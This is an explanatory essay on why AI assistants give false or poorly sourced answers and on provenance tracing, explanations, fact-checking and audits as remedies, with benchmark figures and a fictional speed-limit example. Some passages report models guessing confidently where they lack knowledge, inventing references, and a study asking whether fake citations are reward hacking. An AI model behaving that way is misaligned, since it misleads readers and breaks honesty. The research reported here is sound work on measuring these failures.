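# Provenance tracing, explanations, fact-checking and human audits as remedies for unreliable AI answers

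## Unreliable AI answers, overtrust and the four remedies

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write fluent, well-organised answers. Some are false, some cite documents that don't support them, and some are accurate sentence by sentence but misleading as a whole. Readers often accept them anyway. People who want to fix this usually propose one of four remedies: tracing where an answer came from, having the system explain it, checking its claims automatically, or having a person audit it.

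### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. To answer a question, it computes how likely each word or part of a word is to come next, picks one, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers train the model in two stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model's probabilities match those of a huge body of text. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that human raters or automatic graders score highly.

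No step in that loop looks up a fact. What the model has learned about the world is stored in its parameters, mixed with everything else and normally without a label for its source document.

In retrieval, the system turns the question into search queries, fetches documents and gives the model passages from them along with the question. The model still writes its answer in the same way, but the passages shift its probabilities, and the system attaches links. This helps a lot with recent or obscure facts, but the model's stored knowledge still matters. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) point out in *AA-Omniscience* that a model has to recognise the context and acronyms in a question before it can search well, and that a model that judges its own limits poorly may skip a search it needed.

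Fluency is weak evidence of truth because spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur millions of times in the training text, while a fact such as someone's birthday follows no pattern. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates, each correctly formatted. A plausible falsehood of this kind is usually called a hallucination.

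Kalai and colleagues also prove that some such errors are to be expected after pretraining, even from error-free training text. They compare writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors, on a test set that is half valid text and half random errors. Any language model can serve as a sorter: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They then show that

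error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible errors. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the above-threshold statements and the total that the training text gives them; it tends to be small after pretraining. For birthdays that appear nowhere in the training data, telling valid statements from errors is close to guessing at random, so the first term approaches 1. V/E is tiny, since each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one. The bound then implies that a model that keeps producing birthdays for these people will get nearly all of them wrong. A related result covers facts that appear only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, one should expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

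This result shows that errors come with fitting the training text well, not that every model must make them. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, though it would be useless and match the training text very poorly. Why, then, doesn't post-training teach models to decline more often?

Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks for rewarding guesses. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or a blank, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the human raters whose preferences guide post-training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a polished fabrication can earn more reward than an admission of ignorance.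 If that is right, confident prose is sometimes misleading, because training has made the model sound more confident where it lacks knowledge.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination across all possible inputs. The practical goal would then be to manage and disclose hallucinations. The paper also cites evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty and are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. These findings are compatible, because some errors may be unavoidable even if models may be able to hold back far more of them than they do.

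### Five ways an answer can fail

Researchers often divide hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the user's prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the world. A finer division is more useful for judging remedies, because evidence that exposes one kind of failure can leave another undetected.

The model invented the birthday, so a search for a source would find nothing. An answer can also misreport a real source that the model has in front of it. Kalai and colleagues saw a simple, related error when they asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The prompt contained the evidence, but DeepSeek-V3 still answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. A reader can catch this kind of mistake just by opening the source.

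When a source is false, opening it doesn't show the reader that anything is wrong, because the link works and the passage matches what the model reported. The reader needs separate evidence to find the error. An outdated source was correct when it was written, so the reader needs to check its date.

Misleading omission is hard to identify because every sentence in an answer may be true, leaving no statement to mark wrong, but it can still affect test scores. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, reviews two new models. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about code. The firm attributes the drop to answers that more often left out key facts.

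### A worked example: the 20 mph limit

This example is fictional, and so are the town and its council. A resident asks an assistant with web search whether the town's 20 mph speed limit has made the roads safer. The assistant replies that the limit cut road injuries and supports this with ten claims, a claim being one statement that someone can check as true or false on its own:

1. The council introduced the 20 mph limit in April 2024.
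2. The limit applies to most residential streets in the town.
3. Those streets previously had a 30 mph limit.
4. A council report, to which the answer links, found 21% fewer injuries in the first year.
5. The report compares the twelve months before the change with the twelve months after it.
6. The council paid for new signs and road markings.
7. Average speeds on the affected streets fell by 8 mph.
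8. The main roads through the town kept their old limits.
9. Police can fine drivers who break the limit.
10. The council plans to review the limit in 2027.

Eight of these are true. Claim 4 misreports its source. The linked report is real, but it gives a figure of 12% fewer collisions, which the assistant turned into 21% fewer injuries. Besides swapping the digits, this changes what is counted, since a collision may injure nobody or several people. Claim 7 is false because the fall in speeds it describes did not happen. Many web pages repeat it because their authors copied it from an earlier article that an AI system wrote.

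The answer also omits that traffic on those streets fell over the same period. If traffic fell by 12%, as collisions did, the number of collisions per mile driven did not change, and the headline conclusion has very little support. Correcting claims 4 and 7 would not reveal this.

### Overreliance and appropriate reliance

Whether a wrong answer does harm depends on what the reader does with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines overreliance in the usual way, as accepting incorrect output from an AI system or delegating a decision to it when that is inappropriate. Its example is a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without considering whether it fits the patient's symptoms. The opposite mistake is under-reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means telling right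 answers from wrong ones and accepting or rejecting them accordingly.

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Answer is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

A resident who believes all ten claims about the speed limit relies appropriately on eight and overrelies on two. A neighbour who dismisses anything an AI wrote is right to reject claims 4 and 7, but has no good reason for doing so, and underrelies on the other eight. The missing traffic figure doesn't fit in the table because nobody can accept or reject a statement that isn't there.

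Overtrust is easy to measure badly. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, a user who accepts every answer will also be right 90% of the time, without exercising any judgment. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* makes this point about highly accurate systems, where good results may reflect mere compliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some studies measure only whether the person and the AI together do better than the person alone. That comparison is useful, but it can miss a lot of wrongly accepted advice when good advice outweighs it.

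In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), participants answer a question, see a language model's advice, then answer again. The informative cases are those where the advice conflicts with their first answer. For these cases, the paper separately scores the share of good advice that people switched to and the share of bad advice that they resisted. It also divides the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice, so a ratio of 1 means people don't discriminate between the two at all. Suppose good advice conflicts with people's first answers 60 times and they switch 54 times, while bad advice conflicts 40 times and they switch 30 times. They followed 90% of the good advice and 75% of the bad, for a ratio of 1.2. These people took nearly all the good advice, but they did only slightly better than if they had accepted advice at random.

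### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis runs a test, AA-Omniscience, that helps show how often models answer when they should decline. The current version gives each model 3,000 open-answer questions, once each, without search or other tools. Jackson and colleagues describe the method in their paper on the first version. An automated agent uses authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and software engineering to write questions that only an expert should be able to answer. Models are told to answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

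Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect answers, partial answers and abstentions. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly, but it is easy to misread as the share of all its answers that are wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) puts the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high reasoning effort, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. In November, Artificial Analysis reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Reported rates for leading models therefore range from 4% to 59%, on a test with explicit instructions not to guess.

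Converting the rates into counts changes the picture somewhat. The firm also publishes accuracy and a net score (the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect), from which the approximate outcomes per 100 questions follow:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
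| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 51–63% (implied) |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly, but it gives fewer wrong answers than Opus 5.5 because there are fewer such questions. Carbon may still be the safer choice for a reader who can't check the answers. Excluding partial answers, about one in fourteen of the answers it gives is wrong, compared with roughly one in eight for Fable 5.2. A low rate alone is weak evidence of knowledge, since even the very small model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%.

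Models have improved a great deal on this test. In the first version, in November 2025, the best net score was 4.8 and only three models scored above zero. Fable 5.2 now scores 67, even though Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the questions that had become too easy. The older and newer scores aren't strictly comparable, but the change of questions lowered most models' scores, so it can't explain the gain.

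These are also hard questions put to models without search, so they don't measure how often an assistant that can look things up makes errors in an ordinary session. Nor do they test whether models misreport sources. Audits of real answers, such as the European Broadcasting Union and BBC's audit of answers to news questions, are closer to what readers encounter.

### Four remedies, four questions

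Provenance is the record of where a text, image or claim originated and how it changed along the way. Provenance tracing starts from an answer and ends with a document, a set of training texts or a signed history of a file. For claim 4, it would lead to the council's report, where a reader would find the 12%. For claim 7, it might lead to any of the web pages that repeat the error, unless it went back as far as the article they copied.

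An explanation is supposed to tell the user why the system gave its answer, either in more text or by showing which inputs mattered most. A plausible explanation may not be faithful, meaning it may not report what actually produced the answer. Even if the explanation of claim 7 were faithful ("several web pages gave this figure"), the figure would still be false.

Fact-checking is the only one of the four remedies aimed directly at whether an answer is true. A checker, which may be a person, a software tool, the same model or another one, splits the answer into claims, gathers evidence on each and returns a verdict. The verdicts are only as good as the evidence, and checking the claims in one answer doesn't show how reliable the system's other answers are.

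A human audit shows only that a person has reviewed a sample of the answers, or all of them, and recorded the mistakes they found. A knowledgeable auditor might well ask what happened to traffic, a question that checking the ten claims would not raise, but an auditor in a hurry might just confirm that the council's link works and move on.

Each of these procedures compares the answer with a reference frame, which is a set of facts, sources, criteria and questions. The resident's assistant chose the web pages, the figures and which aspects of road safety to mention. According to this argument, if the assistant also chooses what a checker looks at, all four remedies can fail together.

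## The argument that a model can set the standard for its own answers

In *The Epistemic Suite* (2025), Matthew Kelly of Library Management Australia considers the same four remedies and argues that none of them addresses the real problem. He worries that people treat a model's text as if someone had done the inquiry behind it. He is less concerned about occasional factual errors, which he calls "comparatively tractable".

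### Kelly's argument step by step

Set out as premises and conclusions, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Words such as "error", "bias" and "misinformation" presuppose an outside standard. To call a statement misinformation, you have to know the true information, and to call it biased you need a neutral baseline.
2. People increasingly get their main view of a subject from a model's answer.
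3. The model then supplies the reference frame, so the outside standard is missing and those words no longer apply.
4. Provenance tracing, explanations, fact-checks and audits either need an outside standard or just give the reader more material to take on trust.
5. They therefore leave the core problem alone, which is that readers accept a convincing performance in place of reasons.
6. They may even make it worse, because a list of sources or an official-looking explanation makes an answer more persuasive whether or not the sources are relevant.

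Kelly supports the fourth step by taking each remedy in turn. Readers who already trust a fluent answer may not look at provenance information, and if the model has invented a source, a tracing tool may point to something similar in the training data. Models' explanations of their own answers are not guaranteed to be faithful. Audits happen far from the moment when someone reads the answer. He gives no separate argument against fact-checking, the only remedy that directly tests whether an answer is true.

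The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment on these remedies, but several steps in its argument are testable predictions. For instance, an experiment can settle whether irrelevant citations persuade people.

Kelly also asks whether a fabricated source is an error at all, or a by-product of the training data, or a failure to train the model to admit ignorance. It can be all three. For example, the wrong birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave are still errors, even though they have a good statistical explanation.

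### Three versions that someone could test

"The model supplies the reference frame" can mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

A checker can share the model's errors. Suppose a model gets 10% of its claims wrong, and a checker also misjudges 10% of claims. If their mistakes are unrelated, the checker will miss about a tenth of the model's errors, but if they make the same mistakes, it will miss all of them. The checker's overall accuracy is 90% in both cases, so telling them apart requires testing the model and the checker on claims with known answers and counting how often both get the same ones wrong. In the 20 mph example, a second assistant might well confirm that speeds fell by 8 mph, because it learned from the same web pages or retrieves them. It would probably do better on the injury figure if it opened the council's report.

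The argument can also mean that the reference documents come from models, in which case even a careful, independent checker can fail. A fact-checker who finds a dozen pages giving the 8 mph figure has found only one article and its copies. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) describes models as reliable transmitters that have no access to the reasons why their knowledge is well-founded, so they reproduce whatever errors they take in. Someone could test this version of the argument by tracing each page to its origin and looking for an actual measurement, such as a speed survey for the 8 mph claim.

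Finally, it can mean that the answer determines which questions the reader thinks to ask. The resident would not learn that traffic had fallen, even with a perfect checker and perfect documents. To test this, an experimenter could give some residents the assistant's answer and others only the question, let both groups request any records they like, and count how many in each group ask about traffic. This meaning seems closest to what Kelly has in mind when he writes that the sense of what needs checking fails first. But the problem isn't peculiar to AI, since a council press release that left out traffic could have much the same effect.

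### The same circle in older philosophy

Ancient Greek sceptics knew a general form of this difficulty, called the problem of the criterion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* states it in two premises. You can know that a belief from some source is true only if you first know that the source is reliable. But you can know that the source is reliable only if you first know that some beliefs from it are true. If both premises hold, nobody knows anything. Adding a second source doesn't help, because it needs vetting too, and eventually you have to return to a source you have already used.

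Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, examines attempts to show that a source of belief is reliable by using that same source. To show that sense perception is reliable, you might collect a large sample of perceptual beliefs and count the true ones. If someone believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, for example, you look to see whether it is there. Suppose 97% of the beliefs pass, and you conclude that perception is reliable. That conclusion isn't among the premises, so the argument isn't logically circular, but you used your own eyes to verify each belief. Alston calls this epistemic circularity. Using a camera wouldn't avoid it, since somebody has to look at the photograph.

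Alston thinks the argument can still justify its conclusion. If seeing what looks like a goldfinch, with no reason to distrust the experience, is enough to justify believing that one is there, then you don't have to prove first that eyesight is reliable. Beliefs like this can serve as justified premises, and they can in turn justify the conclusion that eyesight is reliable. But the argument can't persuade someone who truly doubts their senses, because that person won't accept the premises. Nor can anyone reach what Alston calls full reflective assurance, which requires defending every premise, and every premise used in that defence, until you end up citing the reliability of the senses to prove the reliability of the senses. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* accepts some of Alston's limits, adds more, and concludes that his position has more serious drawbacks than he thought.

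Ludwig Wittgenstein is less lenient in *Philosophical Investigations*, where he writes that justification "consists in appealing to something independent". He imagines someone who checks a remembered train time by picturing the page of the timetable. The picture is also a memory, and it can't confirm the first one unless someone can test it. Wittgenstein compares relying on an untested picture to buying extra copies of the same morning paper to make sure that its news is true.

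The web pages that repeat the 8 mph figure are copies of this kind. Language models differ slightly because their copies sometimes disagree. A reader who saw DeepSeek-V3 give three different birthdays for one person could tell, with no other evidence, that at least two were wrong, but would have learned much less from three matching dates.

The sociologist Harry Collins found a similar circle in laboratory science, which he later called the experimenter's regress. Collins (2016), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, recalls that he set it out in 1975, in his first paper on attempts to detect gravitational waves. As Godin and Gingras (2002) put it in *The experimenters' regress*, only good instruments can generate facts, but people can recognise an instrument as good only if it produces facts. If a new detector finds nothing, it may not work or there may be nothing to find.

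Calibration is a partial solution. Physicists can feed a detector a known electrical pulse and see whether the detector registers it. According to Collins's research page at Cardiff University, Joseph Weber, who believed he had detected gravitational waves, could have defended his case for longer by refusing to accept the value of this test. The pulse is only a stand-in for a gravitational wave. People who check AI answers can calibrate in the same way, by planting known mistakes and counting how many a checker finds. The same objection applies, since planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones.

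The question was eventually settled despite the regress. Collins told Reisz (2017), in *Harry Collins is voting to back scientific values*, that the 2015 detection of gravitational waves was one of the greatest scientific discoveries of all time.

### Models as judges of news outlets

Kelly has no data, but *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how models judge when they are given no standard. The researchers showed six models the home pages of 2,286 English-language news outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable, without explaining what "reliable" meant. They compared the models' answers with the ratings of NewsGuard, whose expert evaluators assess outlets on editorial standards, transparency and accuracy. NewsGuard had rated 1,188 of the outlets reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

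The models' ratings matched NewsGuard's for 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets but were less accurate for the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini rated 32% of the reliable outlets as unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. These errors affected right-leaning outlets most. Loru and colleagues think the models probably learned to associate certain political language with misinformation and then applied that association to legitimate journalism. They don't attribute the pattern to partisan preference.

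When the team withheld the home pages and gave the models only the web addresses, Gemini's F1 score, a measure out of 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.86 to 0.78. GPT's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. So the models could produce most of their ratings from what they already associated with an outlet's name. That should worry a reader who assumes that the model has examined the site. Rating from memory isn't obviously a bad method, since a media researcher could probably rate many outlets that way too, but it would do badly on an outlet whose standards had changed since the model's training.

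In another experiment, AI agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 50 people without expertise followed the same procedure. They chose and ranked five of six criteria, read the home page and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. The comparison covered 27 Italian outlets. The agents identified every outlet that NewsGuard considers unreliable but struggled to recognise reliable ones, while the people's verdicts showed no meaningful alignment with NewsGuard's. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first. The agents also ranked ownership transparency highly, much as professional fact-checkers do, whereas people gave more weight to manipulative language and the quality of the writing. With so few outlets, the exact figures don't mean much, but the result weakens the case for relying on ordinary readers' judgment to supply the missing standard.

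Loru and colleagues use the word "epistemia" for the illusion of knowledge that arises when surface plausibility replaces verification. Their experiments support only part of this idea. They show that a model can often match experts without following the experts' procedure. The evidence about what the models do instead is indirect, and much of it consists of keywords the models gave as reasons, which may not reflect how they produced their ratings. The team did not measure whether people who read a model's rating felt that they knew something, or skipped a check because of it. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems.

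Later papers use "epistemia" more broadly. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines it as a structural situation that produces "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". On this definition even a correct answer can cause epistemia, so better accuracy alone wouldn't cure it. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) points out that inquiry needs plausible guesses and provisional conclusions, and argues that the trouble begins when someone treats a plausible answer as a finished result. That is easier to study, because a researcher can observe whether a reader stops at the answer or checks it.

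### Missing standards and unused ones

Kelly's third step is much too strong if it means that nobody has a standard from outside the model. Loru and colleagues had NewsGuard's ratings, which experts can dispute but the models didn't write, so they could report that a model misclassified a third of the reliable outlets. The figure in the council's report is 12%, whatever an assistant writes about it. A speed gun's reading doesn't depend on how many web pages repeat a different number. A proof-checking program applies fixed rules to each line of a formal proof, regardless of who or what wrote it, though a person still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the question they wanted answered.

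Kelly also cites Kurt Gödel's proof that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. This doesn't help the argument much, because a stronger system can sometimes prove the consistency of a weaker one, and looking up a number in a report doesn't require a consistency proof.

The argument rests on an unsupported step from "the model is this reader's main source" to "there is no outside standard". Kelly partly concedes this when he writes that knowledge "can still be established with effort" and describes the problem as a crisis of discernment, in which people can't easily tell which answers need checking. He is describing standards that exist but go unused. No remedy could work without a standard, but if one exists and nobody consults it, a remedy works to the extent that it gets somebody to do so, which researchers can measure. Not every reader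 has to consult it, since one resident who opens the council's report and publishes a correction can help many who never open it.

Some cases fall in between. If the council had never measured speeds before April 2024, nobody could now tell how much they had changed, and the verdict on the 8 mph claim should be "unknown". AI would not have caused that gap, but it could cause similar ones if councils relied on generated summaries and stopped paying for surveys. Kelly's stronger claim would then be closer to the truth.

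### What circularity leaves standing

Someone who favours using models as checkers can reply to Kelly that every method of inquiry is partly circular. If circularity alone disqualified a check, it would disqualify eyesight, and also the speed gun, since a person has to read the display. This reply seems right. Nobody's standards have an ultimate foundation, so Kelly can't object to AI answers just because their standards lack one.

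The reply does little to justify letting a model check itself, though. Alston was writing about what he calls basic sources, whose reliability nobody can argue for without using premises from the source itself. Perception is plausibly one of these, because people can't learn about their physical surroundings without using their senses. A language model is not a basic source, because people have plenty of other ways to find out things like a town's speed limit.

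A better comparison is a case by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Roxanne's gas gauge is reliable, but she doesn't know that. She sees that it reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Her conclusion is true, but her procedure seems worthless, because no reading could have counted against the gauge. A resident who asks the assistant whether it is sure about the 8 mph figure, and takes "yes" as confirmation, is in nearly the same position. The encyclopedia also discusses the view that once you have a reason to think a source unreliable, a circular argument can't restore your justification for trusting it. Anyone who has seen the error rates of language models has such a reason.

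A narrower claim still holds: a check is useful only if the facts could make it fail. Comparing the injury figure with the council's report meets this condition, but checking the 8 mph figure with a second model that learned from the same pages may not. The answer leaves out the traffic figure, so there is no claim to check, and somebody has to raise the question independently.

Kelly's own proposal, the Suite, is meant to prompt such questions. It is a set of twenty "lenses" for examining a model's text, one of which is for spotting uncertainty presented as confident knowledge. A user pastes the method into a chat with a model and asks the model to apply it to a passage. The model returns flags and notes for the user to interpret. Kelly warns users not to treat a model's claim to have run a lens as evidence that it did, but the model still decides what to flag. The Suite might well draw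 attention to the confident headline in the 20 mph answer. Whether it would lead the resident to ask about traffic is unknown, because Kelly reports no trial of it.

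## Tracing claims to cited documents

A citation is the easiest way to let ordinary readers check an answer against an outside source. How much it helps depends partly on how the system produced the citation.

### How citations get into an answer

In the simplest method, the model writes the citation as part of its answer, predicting an author's name or a web address piece by piece like any other text. If the system has given it documents, the model can copy a label such as "[2]", which the system turns into a link. Otherwise the citation comes from the model's parameters and may refer to a source that does not exist.

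A system can also add citations after drafting an answer, by searching for a document that matches each sentence. The documents are real, but the system chose each one to fit a sentence it had already written.

In the third method, the system returns the exact passage. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions Anthropic's Citations API, a developer tool that returns each reference with its exact position in the source document. The reader doesn't have to search a long page, but the passage may still fail to support the claim.

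### Four tests for a citation

A good citation points to a document that exists, is on topic, supports the claim, and is a suitable kind of source for it. Software can easily check whether a link opens. Checking whether the document supports the claim means comparing numbers, dates and qualifications. Judging whether the source is suitable takes some knowledge of the subject, since a personal blog may be fine for a recipe but not for a drug dose.

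Suppose the assistant in the 20 mph example had also linked claim 7 to one of the web pages that repeat the 8 mph figure:

| Test | Claim 4: 21% fewer injuries | Claim 7: speeds fell by 8 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Document exists | Pass | Pass |
| On topic | Pass | Pass |
| Supports the claim | Fail: the report gives 12% fewer collisions | Pass: the page gives 8 mph |
| Suitable source | Pass | Depends on the page |
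| Is the claim true? | No | No |

So opening the link catches claim 4 but not claim 7. The suitability test might help with claim 7 if the page were an anonymous blog, but a local newspaper that had copied the figure would probably pass.

### Citation precision and recall

Researchers usually summarise citation support with two scores:

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

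citation recall = claims that their citations support / claims that need a citation

Suppose the assistant attaches one link to each of claims 1 to 8 and none to claims 9 and 10. The link for claim 4 fails, and the link for claim 6 leads to a budget page that never mentions signs or road markings. Six of the eight links support their claims, so precision is 75%. Six of the ten claims have support, so recall is 60%. Deleting the two bad links would raise precision to 100%, but recall would stay at 60%. Claim 7 is false, but it counts as a success in both scores because its link supports it.

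Some researchers also use the terms precision and recall when they compare an answer's citations with a list of documents that a good answer ought to cite. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) defines precision as |C∩G|/|C| and recall as |C∩G|/|G|, where C is the set of cited documents and G is the list. Suppose the eight links lead to four documents, and the list contains the legal order that set the limit, the council's report and a traffic count. If the answer cites the order and the report but not the traffic count, precision is 2/4, or 50%, and recall is 2/3, or 67%. This kind of recall can reveal that the traffic figure is missing, but only because whoever compiled the list included a traffic count.

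Unsupported claims and missing papers can need different fixes. Chaganti had a small model write research briefs and varied how much of each retrieved paper it saw. When the model saw 1,500 characters instead of 400, the share of cited claims that had support rose from 45% to 58%. Recall of the right papers stayed near 40% because the search step had missed more than half of them.

### Invented references

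Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025) reported an early test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The testers gave the tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They found that tools made up links and cited copies of articles.

Models without web search still invent references often. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it. Of 24,518 responses, 55% named a paper whose title the team could not find in four bibliographic indexes. Rates for individual models ranged from 10% to 98%, and the rate for the five models released in 2026 was 35%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, but it declined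 52% of the requests, and 21% of the references it gave were fabricated. The task was harsh, since 50 of the passages had been published with an invented reference, and a fitting paper may not exist for all of them.

A reference with a real title can still be wrong. When a response led to a real paper, the journal was correct 97% of the time, but the author list was correct only 52% of the time. Typically the model named the first author correctly and invented the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 found real papers about equally often, but Sonnet got the author list right for 29% of those papers and Opus for 79%.

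Asking for sources may make matters worse. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared open models before and after post-training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Requesting citations raised fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more after post-training than before it. One explanation, in line with Kalai and colleagues' account of guessing, is that training rewards answers that look well sourced because few graders open the sources. But Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where real references were hardest to recall, and it didn't. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that post-trained models follow instructions and so produce citations when asked.

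AI systems invent far fewer references when they search the web. Some dead links once led to real pages, so Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, count a link as hallucinated only if it doesn't open and the Wayback Machine, a large web archive, has no copy. By this definition, 3% to 13% of the links from ten systems were hallucinated, while 5% to 18% failed to open. The hallucinated links may include some real pages that the archive never saved. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), which uses later data from users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, reports that only 1% to 2% of links were hallucinated.

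Dead links are also the easiest citation error to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool and let them correct their own answers, the share of dead links fell below 1% for each. GPT-5.1's share fell from 16% to 0.6%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged.

Progress has been less steady in law. In an experiment in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), GPT-5.1 invented 6.6% of its case citations, a higher rate than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Newer models also cite more cases, and less famous ones, so lawyers have more to check. By November 2026, Damien Charlotin's public database listed 2,292 court cases involving fabricated or suspect AI content, according to *GauntletScore* (2026).

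### Working links with weak support

The gap between a working link and a supported claim is much larger. In May 2026, Onweller and colleagues gave 130 research questions to 14 models working as deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report with citations. A program extracted each link along with the sentences it covered and fetched the page. A model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the specific facts. A claim failed the second test if the page contradicted it, left it uncertain or didn't mention it, so a failed claim may still be true.

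Here are eight of the models:

| Model | Link works | On topic | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| OSS-120B (open) | 84% | 69% | 24% |

For the 11 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models that the team classed as frontier models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were on topic, but support for the cited claims ranged from 39% to 77%. The three open models produced a cited report for only 17% to 40% of the questions.

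The team also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, an agent could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than half of GPT-5.4's drop came between 2 and 10 calls. Nearly all the links still worked and led to pages on the right topic.

Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models were overloaded with information. That is plausible, but an agent that runs more searches may also attempt more detailed claims, which are harder to support. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because Onweller and colleagues don't state how many citations each percentage is based on. Their result doesn't conflict with Chaganti's, because reading more of each source is different from collecting more sources.

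The main figures have weaknesses too. A model graded whether the cited pages supported the claims, and the team calibrated it by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its judgments. Model judges also have biases, which a later section covers. For the topic test, the judge received at most 5,000 characters of each page. If the same limit applied to the support test, evidence beyond that point would have counted as missing. The program also assigned a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, some of which the link may not have been meant to cover. The tested models are no longer the newest, since OpenAI and Anthropic have released GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, among others.

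### Later measurements and stricter tests

Later results give little reason to think newer models have solved the problem. *GauntletScore* cites a leaderboard from the company Vectara that tests whether models stick to a document when summarising it. In its October 2026 results, the latest models from xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI added unsupported claims to between 6.5% and 19.2% of their summaries, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025. The rate for Gemini 4 Argon was 12.1%, even though it rarely guesses on AA-Omniscience. Avoiding guesses and staying within a document seem to be fairly separate skills.

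A quotation can be exact without fully supporting the claim it's attached to. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer 222 questions from four clinical guidelines and copy a supporting quotation for each claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied an accurate quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. Most of the others had partial support. The missing evidence was usually in sections that Opus 5 had already read, and when the team searched those sections, they found enough to raise the fully supported share to 85.1%.

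GPT-5 mini did best in this test, at 78.3%, but came last among the frontier models in the test by Onweller and colleagues. So a model's rank in one citation test is a poor guide to its rank in another, at least when one test draws on a few guidelines and the other on the open web.

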